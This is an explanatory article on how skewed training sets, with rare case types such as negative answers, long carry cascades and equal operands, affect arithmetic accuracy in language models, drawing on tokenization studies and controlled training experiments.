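# How skewed training problems affect arithmetic in language models

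## Arithmetic in language models and what a skewed training set is

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. It learns arithmetic from the calculations in that writing or from practice problems that developers add on purpose. Either way, the training set is skewed, meaning that some kinds of problem are very common in it and others are rare. A model trained on it can do well on arithmetic overall but fail on nearly every problem of a rare kind.

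The best current models make few mistakes on plain arithmetic. *Sketchpad* (2026), which presents a small model built to calculate exactly, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 long additions and multiplications. Most of the detailed evidence on skew comes from smaller or older models, because researchers can train those themselves or inspect their internal states.

### Tokens and next-token training

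A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of text listed in its vocabulary. Model families split numbers into tokens differently. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example of 347 + 231 = 578. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 have one token per digit, so they write 5, then 7, then 8, and run the whole network once for each. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have a single token for 578, so they must determine all three digits in one run. The open GPT models of 2025 also have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

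Longer numbers take several tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer splits them into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was more accurate on long additions when the numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end.

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct next token, and training changes the model's parameters to lower that loss. Suppose a digit-by-digit model gives the correct digits of 578 probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The losses are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.69, so most of the correction goes to the last digit. A whole-number model that gives the token 578 a probability of 0.405 (the product of those three) has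 the same total loss, about 0.90, but that loss doesn't show which digit was weak.

To see whether this matters, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition. The digit-by-digit models learned it quickly from every random starting point, but the whole-number models did not do so reliably. The researchers attribute the gap to how the model writes the answer rather than how it reads the question, because models that read whole numbers but wrote digits trained much like the pure digit models. The input format may still matter, since the best models that read digits and wrote whole numbers got 98.9% of answers right, against 85.3% for the best models that used whole numbers throughout.

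### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in general text. Given "3 − 8 =", it continues as its training documents would, perhaps with just the answer or with the answer followed by another exercise. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on questions with good answers, and it treats the same string as a question.

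The distinction between base and tuned models matters because the second round of training has its own mix of problems. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) compared both versions of eight models and found that the base versions mostly fail when the answer is negative, while the tuned versions mostly succeed. They also found subtractions with negative answers in the tuning data for OLMo 2, which are public. Researchers who want to know what models learn from ordinary text therefore test base models, as Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) did in *Modular Arithmetic* when they looked for the neurons that handle each digit position.

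### Why it is hard to write the answer from the left

The operands of a calculation are the numbers it starts from, such as 147 and 255 in 147 + 255. At school, people learn to add them from the right. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, so they write 2 and move the 1, called a carry, to the next column. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so they carry another 1 to the hundreds, and the answer is 402.

When adding 147 and 255 to get 402, a language model normally writes the 4 first. That digit depends on a carry from the tens, which depends on the units. If the second operand changes from 255 to 252, the units make 9, no carry starts, and the answer is 399. Changing the last digit of an operand can therefore change the first digit of the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* that a procedure writing a sum from its highest digit down needs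 access to every digit of both operands before it starts. A procedure that starts from the units needs only two digits and a carry at each step.

They tested this on a model with 10.6 million parameters. Its accuracy on three-digit addition levelled off a little above 85% when the answers' digits were in the usual order, even with 10,000 training examples. It learned the task perfectly from about 2,500 examples when the digits were reversed.

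A cascade is a carry that passes through several columns in a row. In 555 + 446 = 1001, the units column produces a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns, where the digits sum to 9, each pass it on. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes an earlier one-layer model that answered 0901 because it added the carry to the tens column but did not pass it on to the hundreds.

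Subtraction uses borrows instead of carries. In 52 − 17, the 2 is smaller than the 7, so the units column borrows 1 from the tens. The units digit is then 12 − 7 = 5 and the tens digit is 4 − 1 = 3, giving 35. A borrow cascades through columns whose two digits are equal. In 745 − 246 = 499, the units column borrows from the tens, which changes the tens column from 4 − 4 to 3 − 4, so it must borrow from the hundreds.

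The sign makes subtraction harder still, because the model must write it before any digit. The sign depends on the leftmost column where the operands differ. In 325 − 129, the first column is enough to show that the answer is positive. In 555 − 554 and 555 − 556, the operands differ only in the last column, so the model must compare all three before writing its first token. The sign also changes the digits that follow. In 325 − 329, ordinary column subtraction puts a 6 in the units (15 − 9), but the answer is −4, so the model has to subtract the upper digit from the lower one instead (9 − 5). Quirke and colleagues treat these two ways of subtracting as separate sub-tasks, and the sign determines which one applies.

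The loss doesn't directly reward this looking ahead. When a digit-by-digit model writes the first digit of 402, the loss at that position covers only the 4, so the model learns to compute things about the later columns only because they help it predict the 4. A model that writes out its working first, instead of answering straight away, can avoid much of this difficulty because it can work through the columns from the right and copy the result at the end.

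### Skewed training sets, rare cases and absent cases

A case type is a group of problems that share some property, such as a negative answer, two carries or equal operands. If a training set holds *N* problems and *n* of them belong to a type, the type's share is *n*/*N*. The set is skewed when some types have far larger shares than others. This can happen unintentionally, since operands drawn uniformly at random produce some numbers of carries much more often than others.

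A type of problem is rare if it appears a few times in training and absent if it never appears. These terms describe types because almost every individual test problem is new to the model. Quirke and colleagues point out that five-digit addition alone has 10 billion possible questions, of which one of their training runs covers at most a few million. A model's training examples may include thousands of sums with the same pattern of carries as 48,213 + 30,652, even if they don't include that sum.

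*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) is a clear example of absence. It trains small models on two-digit sums in a fixed layout, such as 49+07=056, and then tests them on three-digit sums, such as 201+760=0961. Another test set keeps the small numbers but pads them to the longer layout, as in 049+007=0056. Three-digit sums introduce two things missing from training, the longer layout and the larger numbers, and the padded set tests the layout separately.

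A model has at least a few examples of a rare problem type to learn from, but it can solve an absent type only if what it learned from other training data carries over.

### What an overall score can hide

Sort the test problems into case types so that each problem falls into exactly one. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

$$A = \sum_c w_c \, a_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of type *c* in the test and $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on that type. Suppose 2% of the test problems have negative answers, and the model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its score is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. On a test in which half the answers are negative, the same model would score 0.5.

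The formula also gives a minimum accuracy for each type at a given overall score. The errors on one type cannot exceed the errors overall, so $w_c(1 - a_c) \le 1 - A$. If the overall score is 98%, accuracy on a type that makes up a tenth of the test must be at least 80%, but accuracy on a type that makes up 2% or less could be zero.

GPT-6.1 Sol's result can also be broken down by length. It scored 98.6% overall on a test with 20 problems at each length. All three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, so it got 37 of 40 right (92.5%) at those two lengths and all of the other 180 problems right. Three errors are too few to conclude much more.

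The weights in the formula come from the test, but what the model could learn depends on each problem type's share of the training set. Researchers usually draw the test the same way as the training set, so the weights match the training shares. The score is then least sensitive to the types the model had the least opportunity to learn.

Arithmetic is a good subject for studying skewed training sets because accuracy on each type of problem is easy to measure. Unlike in most subjects, a few lines of code can compute the correct answer to any problem, and a few more can generate as many problems of a given type as needed for training or testing. For the same reason, Quirke and colleagues call addition and subtraction an "exactly-solvable testbed". They don't claim that the mechanisms in their models of around 10 million parameters carry over to large language models, which seem to add in messier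 ways.

### Three explanations of a failure

A model may fail on one case type because it saw too few examples of it. The training loss is an average over problems, so a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 problems has very little effect on it. With batches of 64 problems, such a type appears in roughly one batch out of 156, and the batches in between train the model only on other types. If rarity is the only cause, more examples of the type should fix the failure.

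A type of problem may instead be harder to compute, however often it occurs. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B add as if they looked only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, that column is 4 + 5 = 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units, and a model that looks no further has to guess. The researchers calculate that such a model would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, occurring in 10 of 100 pairs, and the figure falls to 95%. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, which roughly fits either figure. The better evidence is that both models did badly on the first digit in problems built so that the tens digits sum to 9.

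Bie and colleagues saw similar errors in larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, at columns that sum to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns in random problems do, so rarity looks like a poor explanation for the errors. It can't be ruled out, because the frequency of such columns in those models' training text is unknown. Much of the pattern is what would be expected if a model erred at each such column independently with some probability *p*, which gives it a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting *n* of them right. At *p* = 2% and *n* = 15, that chance is 74%.

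The model may also compute the correct answer but fail to write it. Jobanputra and colleagues recovered the correct sign from the internal activations of base models that left out the minus sign. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise recovered correct digits from Qwen3-4B when it wrote wrong ones. If so, the calculation is correct and the error occurs in the last step, when the model converts its internal state into a token.

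The explanations can overlap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model keeps a running estimate of the carry and rounds it down to a whole number, and that errors come from noise near the threshold. By their formula, the estimate for the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 in 147 + 255, and 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 in 147 + 252. The correct carries are 1 and 0, so a very small disturbance is enough to make either one wrong. On that account, the model contains the right information and the problem is also hard. Long carry cascades are both hard and rare, because they require the most looking ahead and random operands seldom produce them. A model's failure on them is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the cause is rarity rather than difficulty.

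## Counting the case types in a set of training problems

Before attributing a model's failures on a case type to the type's rarity in training, it is worth checking that the type was rare. Once the properties that might matter have been chosen, a short function can compute them for every problem in the training file. Dividing the resulting counts by the number of problems gives the share of each case type.

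If the file isn't available but the rule that generated it is, the share of each case type can be calculated from the rule. There are only 1,000,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can go through them all. For longer operands, it is better to derive the shares than to estimate them from a sample, because a sample can miss the rarest types. For example, 100,000 random pairs of numbers below a million have only about a 10% chance of including even one pair of equal numbers.

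### The properties to count

| Property | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the answer | Check whether *a* < *b* in *a* − *b* | 325 − 329 is negative |
| Operand length | Count the digits of each operand | 7 + 482 has lengths 1 and 3 |
| Number of carries or borrows | Work through the columns from the right | 147 + 255 has two carries |
| Cascade length | Count the columns in a row that pass on a carry or borrow | 555 + 446 has length 2 |
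| Equal operands | Check whether *a* = *b* | 482 − 482 |
| Closeness of operands | Count the leading digits they share | 745 − 741 shares two |

Equal operands need their own row because their difference, zero, is neither positive nor negative. An early model by Quirke and colleagues answered such subtractions with −000000 where the training format required +000000. When the answer is negative, it makes sense to count the borrows in *b* − *a*, because the model has to write the digits of that difference.

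Each problem has a value for every property, so it belongs to several case types at once. A type can be common overall but very rare in combination with a type from another property, so it helps to count the combinations too.

### Operand length

Suppose a generator draws both operands uniformly from 1 to 999. Nine of those numbers have one digit, 90 have two and 900 have three. An operand therefore has one digit with probability 9/999, or 0.9%, and three digits with probability 900/999, or 90.1%. Both operands have one digit with probability (9/999)², or about 0.008%.

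Lee and colleagues give the chance of "selecting a 1-digit number" as 0.01%. This fits problems with two one-digit operands, which make up 100 of the 1,000,000 possible pairs if 0 is included, but it is far too low for a single operand. A random training set of 10,000 additions would contain about one problem with two one-digit operands. The researchers included all 100 in their own set of 10,000, along with 900 two-digit and 9,000 three-digit additions, and accuracy improved.

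The same skew appears at any maximum length *D*. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, note that under random sampling about 90% of numbers have *D* digits and 9% have one digit fewer. For training they used a balanced method that draws a length between 2 and *D*, then draws two operands of that length. Each length gets a roughly equal share, but as described, the method never produces operands of different lengths. Such pairs make up about 18% of uniformly drawn problems, and the test sets were uniformly drawn. One of the paper's examples, 20 minus 185, could therefore occur in the test set but not in the balanced training set.

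### Carries and cascades

A column has 100 possible pairs of digits. Of these, 45 sum to 10 or more and always produce a carry, 10 sum to 9 and produce one only if a carry comes in, and 45 sum to 8 or less and never produce one. A column therefore carries with probability 0.45 without an incoming carry and 0.55 with one.

Now take operands from 0 to 999, writing short ones with leading zeros so that every digit is uniform. No column carries with probability 0.55³ = 0.166. All three carry with probability 0.45 × 0.55² = 0.136, because only the units column has to start without help. A single carry can occur in three places:

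- in the units only: 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.111
- in the tens only: 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.111
- in the hundreds only: 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.136

These add up to 0.359, which leaves 0.339 for two carries. This agrees with Lee and colleagues, who say that one or two carries are more likely than none or three. They balanced the four groups at about 2,500 problems each.

| Carries | Operands 0 to 999 | Operands 100 to 999 | Balanced set |
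|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6% | 13.4% | about 25% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 34.4% | about 25% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 36.0% | about 25% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 16.2% | about 25% |

The counts change slightly if every operand must have three digits. The hundreds digits then can't be 0, so the hundreds column carries more often and three carries become more common than none. With or without this requirement, the most common number of carries is less than three times as frequent as the least common, which is a mild skew compared with the skew in length. The skew in carries grows with the number of columns. At ten digits, only 0.25% of additions have no carry and 0.21% carry in every column.

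Cascades are much rarer. A cascade needs one column that produces a carry by itself, with probability 0.45, and then columns that sum to exactly 9, each with probability 0.1. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least *k* further columns is

$$P(k) = 0.45 \times 0.1^k$$

This gives 4.5% for one further column, 0.45% for two, as in 555 + 446, and 0.0045% for four, a tenfold drop with each extra column. In an addition with *n* columns, a cascade through *k* further columns can start in any of *n* − *k* places, so the share of problems that contain one is close to (*n* − *k*) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ.

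For 10-digit questions, Quirke and colleagues give the deepest class of cascades a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. They may mean cascades through at least four further columns, since the formula gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for these and two of their examples, 55555 + 44446 and 54321 + 45679, cascade through exactly four. They can't mean a carry that runs from the units through all nine other columns, which would occur less than once in a billion problems.

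In subtraction, the upper digit is smaller than the lower in 45 of the 100 digit pairs, which forces a borrow. The digits are equal in another 10, where the column needs a borrow only if the column to its right does. These counts match those for carries, so a borrow cascades through *k* further columns with the same probability as a carry.

### Negative answers, equal operands and close operands

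The answer to *a* − *b* is negative when the leftmost column needs to borrow. With one column, this happens with probability 0.45. With two, the left column needs to borrow if its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit (probability 0.45) or if the two digits are equal and the right column borrows (0.1 × 0.45), for a total of 0.495. With three, the probability is 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.495 = 0.4995. Jobanputra and colleagues give matching counts for operands from 0 to 999, with *a* smaller than *b* in 499,500 of the 1,000,000 pairs, larger in another 499,500, and equal in the remaining 1,000.

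If a generator draws both operands of a subtraction uniformly from *M* numbers, the operands are equal with probability 1/*M* and the answer is negative with probability (1 − 1/*M*)/2. About half of the answers are negative whatever the range, but the share of problems with equal operands falls as the range grows, from 10% for single digits to 0.1% for numbers below 1,000 and one in a million for numbers below 1,000,000.

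A case type with a very small share can be absent from a training set by chance. If a type has share *p* and the training set has *N* problems, the expected number of examples is *Np* and the chance of having none is about e^(−*Np*). The training runs of Quirke and colleagues used between 1 million and 4 million problems. With purely random six-digit subtractions, the smallest run would contain an average of one problem with equal operands and have a 37% chance of containing none. The largest run would contain about four on average.

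Close operands are rare for the same reason. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small models to decide which of two four-digit numbers was larger, a comparison a model must also make to find the sign of a subtraction. When both numbers are drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999, most comparisons need only the first digit. The numbers share their first digit in 11% of pairs, their first two in 1.1% and their first three in 0.11%.

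To include more of the hard pairs, the researchers built five equally large groups in which the first 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 digits had to match. About 22.2% of the training examples therefore have equal numbers. The researchers state 20%, which counts only the group in which all four digits had to match. In the other groups, the remaining digits are random and sometimes all match too, for example in a tenth of the pairs that must share three digits. The difference is harmless here, but it is a reason to count the finished problems rather than rely on the generator's settings.

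A combination of properties can also be rare when one of the properties is common. If operands are drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, about half of subtractions have negative answers, but only 45 of the 1,000,000 possible pairs are problems like 3 − 8, with two one-digit operands and a negative answer. A training set of 10,000 problems drawn this way would probably contain none of them.

### What generator filters remove

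Uniform sampling gives about half of all subtractions a negative answer, so if negative answers are scarce in a training set, there must be another cause. Some generators reject them. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters on 90,000 problems with numbers of up to three digits. They required the first operand of every subtraction and division to be at least as large as the second, so the 2,001,000 possible problems include 500,500 subtractions but no negative answers. The model solved over 80% of held-out problems, but these were of the same kind, so the score does not measure performance on negative answers.

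The rule *a* ≥ *b* changes the other properties too. A borrow out of the hundreds column always means a negative answer, so the rule removes every problem with three borrows. Of the remaining problems, 33.2% have no borrow, 44.5% have one and 22.3% have two. The share of problems with equal operands doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the rule keeps all of them and removes about half of the others.

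Other filters exclude negative answers indirectly. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) limited its subtraction data to problems in which both operands and the answer had three digits, so that all numbers would come from the same distribution. This rule keeps 320,400 of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. It removes every pair with a negative answer and every pair less than 100 apart, including equal operands. The addition set also has 320,400 problems, which is the number of pairs whose sum has three digits. If the same rule applied there, no addition carried out of the hundreds column, and the set had no problems with three carries.

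A model can also do badly on negative answers even when they were common in training. Quirke and colleagues found that their initial model was worse at subtraction when the answer was negative. If they drew the operands uniformly, about half of the subtractions in training had negative answers, so difficulty explains the model's errors better than rarity does.

### Negative answers in human-written problems

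People who write word problems have reason to avoid negative answers, since most stories are about things like apples, ages and prices. The best-known collection is GSM8K, which has about 8,500 school-level problems. Human workers wrote them, according to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) state that GSM8K's answers are positive integers, except for "a few problems, likely errors". They followed the same rule in GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems they commissioned to match GSM8K.

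Datasets derived from GSM8K usually keep its restriction to positive integer answers. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) describes a benchmark of linked GSM8K questions with changed numbers, where the final answer is still a positive integer. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write new problems from GSM8K examples and had the numbers adjusted wherever the answer wasn't a positive integer. GSM-Hard, a version of the GSM8K test set with altered numbers, is an exception. *MARIO* (2024) criticises it because the alterations can conflict with common sense, for instance by implying a negative age, and advises against using it until its errors are corrected.

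All of this concerns final answers, but an earlier calculation in a solution could have a negative result even if the last does not. There appears to be no published count of such steps. One would be easy to make, because GSM8K's solutions annotate their calculations, and *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) describes using those annotations to extract the arithmetic from the test set. The count would be approximate, since Zhang and colleagues found that the solutions do not all follow the same format.

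The tuning data for language models have the same gap. Jobanputra and colleagues name three sources for the negative-answer subtractions in OLMo 2's tuning data (GSM8K, the MATH problem set and the instruction collection Tülu 3), but they don't say how many come from each. Few of GSM8K's final answers are negative, so its examples must be either intermediate steps or some of those few answers. The researchers only speculate that these data explain why the tuned models write the minus sign.

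There also seems to be no count for ordinary web text, although researchers have counted how often individual numbers occur. Counting is difficult partly because the minus sign is also a hyphen, so "3-8" may be a subtraction, a page range or a football score. *Just Add Functions* (2019) mentions hyphenated words as a reason for not changing how the sign is tokenized in Wikipedia text. *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction* (2020) ignores plus and minus signs in its study of numbers in financial news and scientific papers, which makes every number positive.

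Base models may leave out the minus sign because negative answers were rare in their training data. This common explanation is an assumption without a count of the subtractions with negative answers in that data. Human-written word problems make it plausible, but they are a tiny part of the training text, which also includes temperatures, bank balances and algebra exercises from the web.

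## What controlled training experiments show about rare cases

Researchers can't easily show that rarity causes a base model's errors without a count of the case types in web text, so they generate the training set themselves. They can then change the share of one case type, train a small model on each version, and compare the results.

### Why a rare case type has little effect on training

The training loss is an average over problems, so it splits by case type in the same way as overall accuracy:

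$$L = \sum_c p_c L_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of type *c* in the training set and $L_c$ is the model's average loss on that type. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model, is weighted by the same shares.

In six-digit subtraction with uniformly drawn operands, the operands are equal in one problem in a million, or about once every 15,600 batches of 64. A model that has learned the shortcut of writing a plus when the first operand is larger and a minus otherwise would get the sign wrong only when the operands are equal and the training format requires a plus.

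If the model gives the correct sign a probability of 1% on those problems, its loss on them is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, which adds only 0.0000046 to the average loss. Raising the probability of one correct digit from 99.9% to 99.91% on all the other problems would lower the average by about 0.0001, over 20 times as much as fixing the shortcut completely.

The imbalance shrinks as training continues. Once the loss on the common types is close to zero, the rare types account for most of the remaining loss. Frequency weighting therefore predicts that a model will learn rare types late, but not that it will never learn them.

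### Rare answers and hard answers

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small models on a task in which some answers are naturally much rarer than others. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. Two random numbers have GCD *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²), which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and 0.006% for 100. The models trained on newly generated pairs of numbers up to a million, in epochs of 300,000 pairs.

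A model that read and wrote numbers in base 30 learned to recognise a GCD of 25 around epoch 50, 8 around epoch 220 and 27 around epoch 660. This order only partly matches how common the GCDs are. A GCD of 8 is about 11 times as common as 27, and the model learned it earlier. But the model learned 25 long before 8, even though 25 is almost as rare as 27.

The likely reason is that divisibility by 25 is easier to detect. In base 30, it depends only on a number's last two digits, while divisibility by 8 or 27 depends on the last three. Rarity still had an effect. When Charton replaced 5% of the training data with problems whose GCDs were uniformly distributed, the model reached the same point in 175 epochs instead of 660.

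A model can fail to learn even a common answer. About 6.8% of random pairs have a GCD of 3, but the base-10 model answered 1 for all of them. The last digits of a base-10 number don't show whether 3 divides it. A base-1000 model had seen nearly 4 million pairs with a GCD of 3 by epoch 188 but got only 0.2% of such pairs right. Five epochs later, it got 93% right. Its failure at epoch 188 therefore didn't mean that these pairs were rare or that it couldn't learn them.

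The base-10 model could recognise only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, but these included the most common ones, so it scored 84.7% on random pairs.

### Training on long numbers and testing on short ones

Nogueira and colleagues compared a skewed training set with a balanced one for addition. They trained T5, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters, on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 60 digits. The skewed set drew the numbers uniformly, while the balanced set gave each length from 2 to 60 digits an equal share. They tested both versions of the model on both kinds of problem.

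| Training set | Accuracy on uniform test | Accuracy on length-balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 1.4% |
| Length-balanced | 100% | 100% |

The balanced test always uses two operands of the same length, and the uniform training set probably contained no such problems for 56 of the test's 59 lengths. A uniformly drawn number has 57 digits or fewer with probability 1 in 1,000, so both operands do with probability 1 in a million. A set of 100,000 problems would probably contain no such pair.

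The score of 1.4% is lower than expected from these numbers. To score 100% on the uniform test, the model must have solved almost all problems with two 59-digit or two 60-digit operands, which make up 3.4% of the balanced test as the paper describes it. The paper has no breakdown by length that would explain the difference, but the model still failed on nearly all shorter numbers.

More data from the same distribution may not help with a type of problem that is missing from it. Nogueira and colleagues also trained a larger T5 on numbers of up to 30 digits and tested it on 60-digit numbers. It got between 20% and 50% right whether it trained on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million examples. In one answer, written with a power of ten beside each digit, the model produced the first 23 places correctly, skipped the next ten and continued to the end.

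In theory, a model trained to add long numbers should also be able to add short ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* for training sets in which at least one operand has *n* digits. They treat a short number as a long one with zeros in its upper places. Training then covers every combination of digits and carries in each column, so a model that has learned all the columns can also add short numbers.

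Xu and colleagues assume unlimited training and a model that settles on the column-by-column rule. Other rules may fit the same data, such as one that works only for answers of about 60 digits. Most of the number formats Nogueira and colleagues tried also have no leading zeros, so a short number looks different from anything in the uniform training set. As an exception to their own argument, Xu and colleagues note that the model fails on shorter numbers if both operands in training always have *n* digits and a leading digit above, say, 5.

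Lee and colleagues report that models trained on numbers of every length but one struggled with the missing length, even though they had seen both shorter and longer numbers.

The length of the answer matters too. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* describes training BART only on sums in which both operands and the answer had three digits. The model solved every test problem of that kind, but none of 1,500 sums of three-digit numbers with a four-digit answer, such as 500 + 600. In subtraction, it solved none of 1,500 problems with three-digit operands and a two-digit answer, such as 550 − 500. The operands looked like those in training, but the training problems had no answers of either length.

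### Leaving out numbers and digits

Lee and colleagues tested problem types that were rare in training rather than absent. They used additions with operands of up to three digits, padded with zeros so that short and long problems had the same layout. Balancing the training set either by number of digits or by number of carries improved accuracy. Training on uniformly sampled problems gave fairly poor results even on two-digit addition, and the researchers suspect that the model saw too few examples. In a uniform set of 10,000 problems, only about 100 have no operand longer than two digits, compared with 1,000 in their digit-balanced set.

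Another experiment left 500 of the 1,000 possible operands out of training completely. A model that wrote the digits of its answers in reverse order still scored 100% on problems with those numbers.

This result shows that the model does more than fill in an addition table, which has a row and a column for every number. An algorithm can work out many missing entries from the others because each entry is its row number plus its column number. But if a number never occurs in training, its whole row and column are empty, so the algorithm can't fill them in. The model can still solve problems with that number because it processes numbers as digits. If 482 is missing, training on 412 and 389 still covers each of its digits in the same place.

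Removing a digit from one place did more damage. Lee and colleagues trained separate models, each on data in which no operand had a 5 in just one place (the units, tens or hundreds). The table gives the results for reversed answers.

| Place with no 5 in training | Accuracy on problems with a 5 there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% to 100% | 99.97% |
| Units | 66% | 93.31% |
| Tens | 94.2% | 98.85% |
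| Hundreds | 85.45% | 97.18% |

About 19% of random problems have a 5 in the units of at least one operand. An error rate of 34% on those problems would lower the overall score by 6.5 points, which is nearly all of the drop from 99.97% to 93.31%. The additional errors were therefore mostly on problems with the missing digit.

The model still solved two-thirds of those problems, presumably because it had learned something about the digit 5 from seeing it in the tens and hundreds places. The results suggest that a model handles a new number more easily when it has already seen each digit in the same place during training.

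### Sorting numbers after uniform training

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999. It reached 100% accuracy on test problems drawn the same way, but its accuracy was below 10% when the list had one number of each length from one to four digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920.

The probability of drawing four numbers with those lengths, in any order, is

$$24 \times 0.001 \times 0.009 \times 0.09 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0000175$$

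The paper lists 100,000 training examples for sorting but doesn't repeat the figure for the uniform version. A set of that size would contain about two such problems.

Difficulty is a less plausible explanation here, because a longer number is always larger and the model can ignore the digits. The model had also seen many numbers of different lengths together, since about 26% of uniform problems have one three-digit number and three four-digit numbers. It evidently learned to sort these without learning a rule that worked for all lengths.

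Another test used four-digit numbers that shared their first three digits, so only the last digit mattered. The model put the last digits in the right order about 70% of the time. A training set of 100,000 problems would almost certainly contain none in which all four numbers are this close, but about 500 would contain a pair this close, so the model had some practice at comparing last digits.

### What a model learns first

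To explain the order in which a model learns the parts of a task, Zhao and colleagues use mutual information. This measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two quantities are independent. The researchers applied it to sums of four operands, but two operands from 0 to 999 are enough to show the idea.

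If the first operand ends in 3, the sum is equally likely to end in any digit, because the last digit of the other operand is random. The mutual information between the last digit of the first operand and the last digit of the sum is therefore zero. The leading digits are more useful. If the hundreds digit of the first operand is 9, the sum reaches 1,000 about 95% of the time, compared with 5% if that digit is 0. A model can learn this relationship without using the other columns.

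Other relationships appear once the model can predict carries. If one operand ends in 3 and the units column carries, the other operand must end in 7, 8 or 9, so the sum must end in 0, 1 or 2. The operand's last digit now gives information about the answer's last digit.

Zhao and colleagues found that their models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. This happened even when the models wrote the units first. Each sharp drop in the loss came as the model's predictions began to match one more of these relationships.

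To test whether the early steps were necessary, the researchers trained models that wrote their answers in reverse. They kept the training answers correct but removed the loss on the thousands digit. The error rate on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. The effect was weaker in some other versions. For example, with answers in the usual order, replacing the hundreds digit with a random one made learning the tens and units about five times slower but didn't prevent it. These experiments support the proposed order of learning, but they don't show how the model represents a carry internally.

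The same reasoning helps explain why models neglect rare cases. When two random four-digit numbers are compared, a number that starts with 9 is the larger one about 94% of the time, and a number that starts with 1 about 6% of the time. The last digit matters only when the first three digits match, which is rare, so changing it from 0 to 9 raises the chance that the number is larger by only 0.1 percentage points. A model that learns the strongest relationships first will therefore start with the first digit, and the last digit will have very little effect on its loss.

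### Rare cases that models still solve

Some case types are extremely rare in training but cause little trouble. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sums of two, three or four operands drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, then tested them on three case types they considered under-represented. The shares in this table are calculated from the sampling rule.

| Case type | Share with two operands | Accuracy | Share with four operands | Accuracy |
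|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 13% | 99.99% | 0.011% | 95.17% |
| All operands share their first two digits | 0.9% | 99.98% | 0.00009% | 97.07% |
| Sum within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 0.5% | 98.03% | 0.5% | 95.25% |

The first type is common with two operands, so the 99.99% is weak evidence about rare cases. The second is more informative because a training set of a million problems would contain only about one example with four operands that share their first two digits, such as 314 + 316 + 311 + 319. The model still got 97% of these right, and the researchers had selected models whose ordinary test accuracy was above 97%. It probably needed no special practice, because adding close numbers involves the same steps as adding any others.

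Sums near a multiple of 1,000 were over 5,000 times as common in four-operand training as the other case type, but the model was less accurate on them. An error of 1 in such a sum can change every digit, as between 2,999 and 3,000. For these two case types, difficulty predicts the model's accuracy better than rarity does.

The number of examples a model needs also depends on how hard the problem is. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained models to halve a number if it was even and to compute 3*n* + 1 if it was odd. The models worked in six bases, and the base affected how far carries could travel.

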